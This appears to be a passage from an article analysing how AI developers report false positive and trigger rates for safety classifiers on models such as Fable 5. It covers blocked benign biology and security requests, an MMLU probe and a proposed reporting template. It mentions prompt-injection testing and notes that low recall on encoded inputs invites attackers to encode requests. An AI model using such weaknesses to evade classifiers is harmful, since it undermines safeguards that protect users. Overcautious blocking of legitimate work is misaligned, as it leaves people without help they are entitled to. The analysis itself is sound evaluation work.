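OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a comparable rate for its cyber safeguards. Anthropic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a classifier on the 74 technical tasks. But the same model had refusals in most runs of the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues used, so the zero rate applies only to the 74 tasks.

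Developers of prompt-injection detectors often publish a false positive rate, usually measured on a public test set. The rate can be accurate and still mislead, because it depends on the test data. Prompt Guard 2, for example, flags about 3% of harmless sentences containing trigger words, at most 0.6% of Liu's tool outputs, and 15% of Shire and Kim's security prompts.

### Triggers and errors

A trigger rate counts correct blocks as well as false positives, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out about Fable 5's "under 5%" figure. That figure is an upper limit on total disruption, not a measure of false positives. The limit also applies only to the average, so a small group of technical users could have a far higher rate.

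The cap also left out the hidden safeguard on building advanced AI models, which didn't trigger a fallback. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) gives the figure as 0.03% of developers, which is a different claim. If 0.03% of requests were affected at random, about 26% of developers who sent 1,000 requests each would be affected at least once. Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in a few organizations, so the real share of developers was probably much smaller, but readers couldn't calculate it from the share of traffic alone.

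*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that users should accept the 5% rate because Anthropic could not yet have cut it to 1%, and the realistic alternative was to use the weaker Opus model 100% of the time. This is a good argument for users whose flagged requests go to Opus automatically, since Opus would have handled those requests anyway, but it is weaker for developers who get an error instead. Anthropic could also have waited for better classifiers, which it says would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

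### Reductions without a starting level

The two 85% reductions are easy to confuse. In July, Anthropic compared cyber interventions on two models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. In August, it compared biology fallbacks on Fable 5 before and after an update. That update mainly helped students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions, but a security analyst who remembered only "85% fewer" might expect fewer blocks on their own work too.

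Axios and Pogorelec each reported a 60% reduction, but for different releases. The Axios figure is for Fable 5.1, released in September, while Pogorelec's compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1. If both figures applied to the same traffic and used the same unit, only 16% of Fable 5's cyber interventions would remain. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that they do, so the 16% figure is a guess.

Axios reports that Fable 5.1 makes 60% fewer interventions than Fable 5, but false positives may have fallen by less. In the system card, Anthropic promises fewer false positives, which it defines as blocks it didn't intend, but gives no percentage in the text. Suppose Fable 5 made 100 interventions: 20 correct blocks of attacks, 50 deliberate blocks of legitimate work and 30 false positives. If a new policy removed all 50 deliberate blocks and a better classifier removed 10 false positives, interventions would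 fall by 60% but false positives by only a third. Something like this probably happened, because Fable 5.1 allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code that Fable 5 blocked on purpose.

Anthropic doesn't count blocks within its safety margin as false positives, which is how it can report both a wider margin and fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

Nobody can judge whether a reduction justified the missed attacks without knowing the starting level. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, calls Opus 5's safeguards "a great trade" for anyone who can accept 99% instead of 100%, apparently meaning the share of harmful requests caught. The table shows what an 85% reduction would achieve if one security request in 1,000 is harmful and nearly all the avoided interventions were wrong.

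| FPR before | FPR after | Wrong blocks avoided per extra missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | about 8,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.015% | about 85 |

If a wrong block costs $5, the trade is worthwhile in the first case as long as a missed attack costs less than about $42,000, but in the second case only if it costs less than about $425. The 85% figure would be the same in both cases. Users' complaints suggest that Fable 5's rate on security work was closer to the first case, so thezvi may well be right.

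### Calls, runs and sessions

The 42% comes from FrontierBench, a set of 74 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic gives two rates for each model, which is unusual and helpful.

| | Share of calls flagged | Share of runs with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% |

The share of calls is normally the lower of the two, because one flagged call is enough to count a whole run. For Fable 5 it is higher. The flagged runs made up 26% of all runs but contained at least 42% of all calls, so on average they must have been at least twice as long as the others:

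(42/26) / (58/74) ≈ 2.1

Longer runs have more chances to be flagged, and the weaker fallback model may also need more steps. Repeated flags on the same conversation are another possible explanation. If the flagged runs were only about twice as long as the others, nearly every call in them was flagged. A user who saw only the 26% figure might expect only occasional interruptions.

None of these runs involved an attack, so the 42% is close to a false positive rate in the broad sense that includes intended blocks. But Anthropic doesn't report biology and cybersecurity separately, and at the time it blocked most biology on purpose. The tasks are also much harder than most users' work.

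"60% fewer interventions per session" also does not necessarily mean that 60% fewer sessions are interrupted. If 5 of 100 sessions had ten interventions each and now have four each, the average per session has fallen by 60%, but the same 5 sessions are still interrupted. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply "under 5%" by 0.4 to get "under 2%".

Some published figures measure lost performance instead of blocks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical weights, and Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to cyber safeguards. The gap combines the share of tasks affected with the points lost on each, so it could mean that 10% of tasks lost about half their score or that half of them lost about a tenth. It is still useful to a buyer because it includes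 the performance lost to weaker fallback answers, which a block rate leaves out.

### How an overall score hides a subject

Independent testers had the same problem when they scored Fable 5 in June. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked at nothing else would conclude that refusals hardly mattered. But accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

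The article's figures also show how denominators can get lost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of tasks. Its pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall. For these three rates to fit together, the diverted tasks would have to make up about 15% of the total:

(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 0.15

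So the 35% and the pass rates probably don't cover the same set of tasks.

### System card results with and without classifiers

The lowest rates in Anthropic's system cards come from tests with the production classifiers switched off. One test uses harmless prompts on sensitive topics in 16 policy areas and seven languages. On the API, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them, a figure that covers only the model's trained refusals. The separate classifiers for the same model flagged 42% of calls on FrontierBench.

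Even scores from the same test can't always be compared across documents. Fable 5's refusal rate on claude.ai was 0.49% in the July card and 0.59% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of the test. A new model's score should therefore be compared with the old model's score in the same card.

A second test, also run without the classifiers, used 61 dual-use and benign security prompts in Claude Code, ten times each. The model behind Fable 5.1 helped in 98.4% of attempts, so it failed in about 10 of 610. Those failures could come from ten prompts that each failed once, or from one prompt that failed every time. An operator would treat scattered failures as noise, but a prompt that always fails as a gap in what the model can be used for. The prompts include requests to test websites for vulnerabilities, which the production classifiers might well block.

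The Fable 5.1 card charts the classifiers' block rates on two samples of real traffic. For the first, Anthropic used monitoring probes to pick out requests to find vulnerabilities. The second, which matters more to analysts, contains sessions that a language model classed as purely defensive, such as incident response, patching and secure coding. Anthropic took these from cyber-related traffic sampled from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

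This is better evidence than invented prompts, but it probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. If the older models kept blocking an analyst's work, she may have taken it elsewhere. A session that mixes log analysis with running a malware sample might not be classed as purely defensive, though an analyst may do both in an hour. The results also compare models, not access levels or kinds of input, so they don't show the false positive rate for verified analysts or for people who mostly submit encoded data.

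A rate from another chapter may be closer to what an incident responder experiences. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran Fable 5.1 on office and coding tasks with prompt injections planted in the material. The classifiers triggered a fallback in 23% of all runs and in roughly half of the coding runs. The inputs contained real attacks, so the 23% isn't a false positive rate for harmless data. But the user's task was legitimate in each case, as it is when a responder investigates a log full of an intruder's commands.

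### Recall at the same threshold

A vendor can reach any false positive rate by missing more attacks, so the figure means little without recall at the same threshold. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report both. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

The labels came from that stronger classifier, so the recall measures agreement with it. If both systems wrongly flag a base64 log, their shared error counts as a success. The 1% also has different consequences from a blocking classifier's 1%, because self-assessment runs after Claude has responded and sets a priority for human review. A wrong flag therefore mainly takes up a reviewer's time.

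Anthropic's figures for its blocking classifiers have the opposite gap. Anthropic gives the share of attempts blocked by the classifier it trained against the Amazon researchers' technique, but no rate for the extra flags on routine coding. The Fable 5.1 card reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful requests, meaning they catch essentially all of them, but a filter that blocked every request would do equally well.

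### The 120-question probe

An outside test from June shows how a high false positive rate can be consistent with a low one. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The testers submitted each question separately through Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, so the testers could attribute the blocks to Fable 5's classifiers.

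| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which are calculated as if the questions were a random sample. Taking the first 15 isn't random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

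Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 60 questions (72%) in the four subjects related to biology and chemistry, and none in the other subjects. If each session were one question, it could block 72% of questions in these four subjects and still trigger in under 5% of sessions, as long as they made up less than 7% of sessions. The overall rate of 36% depends on the testers' choice to take half their questions from these subjects. They would have found 0% if they had tested only mathematics and philosophy, and 100% if they had tested only high-school biology.

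The testers call the result a "mis-fire", but most of the blocks probably followed Anthropic's policy. At launch, Anthropic announced that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. One blocked question asked about natural selection in giraffes, and the answer could not help anyone build a weapon. All 43 blocks are false positives in the broad sense, but very few may count under Anthropic's narrower definition.

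The consequences in this test were worse than the announcement suggested. Claude Code returned a usage policy error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. The testers warn that one such error can stop a larger job that depends on several agents.

Security analysts are most likely to read too much into the computer security result, where none of the 15 questions was blocked. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 20%. The questions also come from exams, and Anthropic lists "certifications and education" as benign use. They cover concepts rather than the logs, code and encoded commands that an analyst submits.

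But reports from the same month describe refusals on cybersecurity tasks. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" if they touched on cybersecurity. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Vals AI's nearly 100% refusal rate also included cybersecurity questions. According to the probe, the cyber classifier may react more to code and practical work than to concepts, which would reconcile these reports with the probe's result of zero.

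The testers emphasize the probe's most striking comparison, that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, but the evidence for it is weak. Fable 5 blocked 26 of the 30 questions in the two subjects, and the four it let through were all about virology. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. The biology blocks themselves are well established.

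### What a useful report should contain

At a minimum, a vendor's report on false positives should state:

- the guardrail, its version and threshold, and the group of users it applied to
- the dates and the unit, with a rate per session as well as per request
- where the harmless items came from, and whether they include requests that were blocked
- who labeled them, and how often the labelers agreed
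- how many wrong blocks were errors and how many were intended
- a separate rate for each main kind of input, with the number of items tested
- recall at the same threshold
- what the user received: a refusal, an error or a fallback answer

An imaginary vendor might fill this in for version 3 of its cyber misuse classifier, at the default threshold, for unverified users in October 2026. The vendor samples each kind of input at random from live traffic, including blocked requests. Two security analysts label every request without seeing the classifier's decision, and they agree on 96%. Flagged requests go to a smaller model. To measure recall, the vendor also tests the classifier on 200 harmful requests of each kind.

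| Kind of input | Share of harmless requests | Harmless requests reviewed | Blocked in error | Blocked on purpose | FPR per request (95% interval) | Harmless sessions with a block | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions and writing | 80% | 5,000 | 3 | 2 | 0.1% (0.04–0.23%) | 0.4% | 95% |
| Ordinary coding | 15% | 3,000 | 15 | 9 | 0.8% (0.5–1.2%) | 6% | 93% |
| Security work in plain text | 3% | 2,000 | 50 | 70 | 6.0% (5.0–7.1%) | 20% | 91% |
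| Encoded and structured inputs | 2% | 2,000 | 150 | 50 | 10.0% (8.8–11.4%) | 30% | 78% |

The overall FPR, weighted by traffic, is 0.58%, and a vendor that published only one number would probably choose this one. The last row accounts for 2% of harmless requests but about a third of the wrong blocks.

In the table, most of the wrong blocks on plain-text security work were intended under the vendor's policy, so a better classifier would remove fewer than half of them unless the policy also changed. On encoded and structured inputs, three-quarters of the wrong blocks were classifier errors. Recall is also lowest on these inputs, so the classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless poorly, and moving the threshold would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. Decoding the data before classifying it would be a better first step. If the sample is large enough, the vendor should split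 this row further, since access tokens, base64 commands and JSON records may be misclassified for different reasons.

When the vendor releases version 4, it should run both that version and the previous one on the same new sample. It could then report the starting false positive rate along with the reduction, and customers could see whether recall had changed.

One good reason for a vendor not to publish the whole table is that attackers who see a recall of 78% on encoded inputs will learn to encode their requests. The vendor could publish only overall recall and share the breakdown with outside auditors. The FPR for each kind of input helps attackers much less, and it is the figure that technical users need most.
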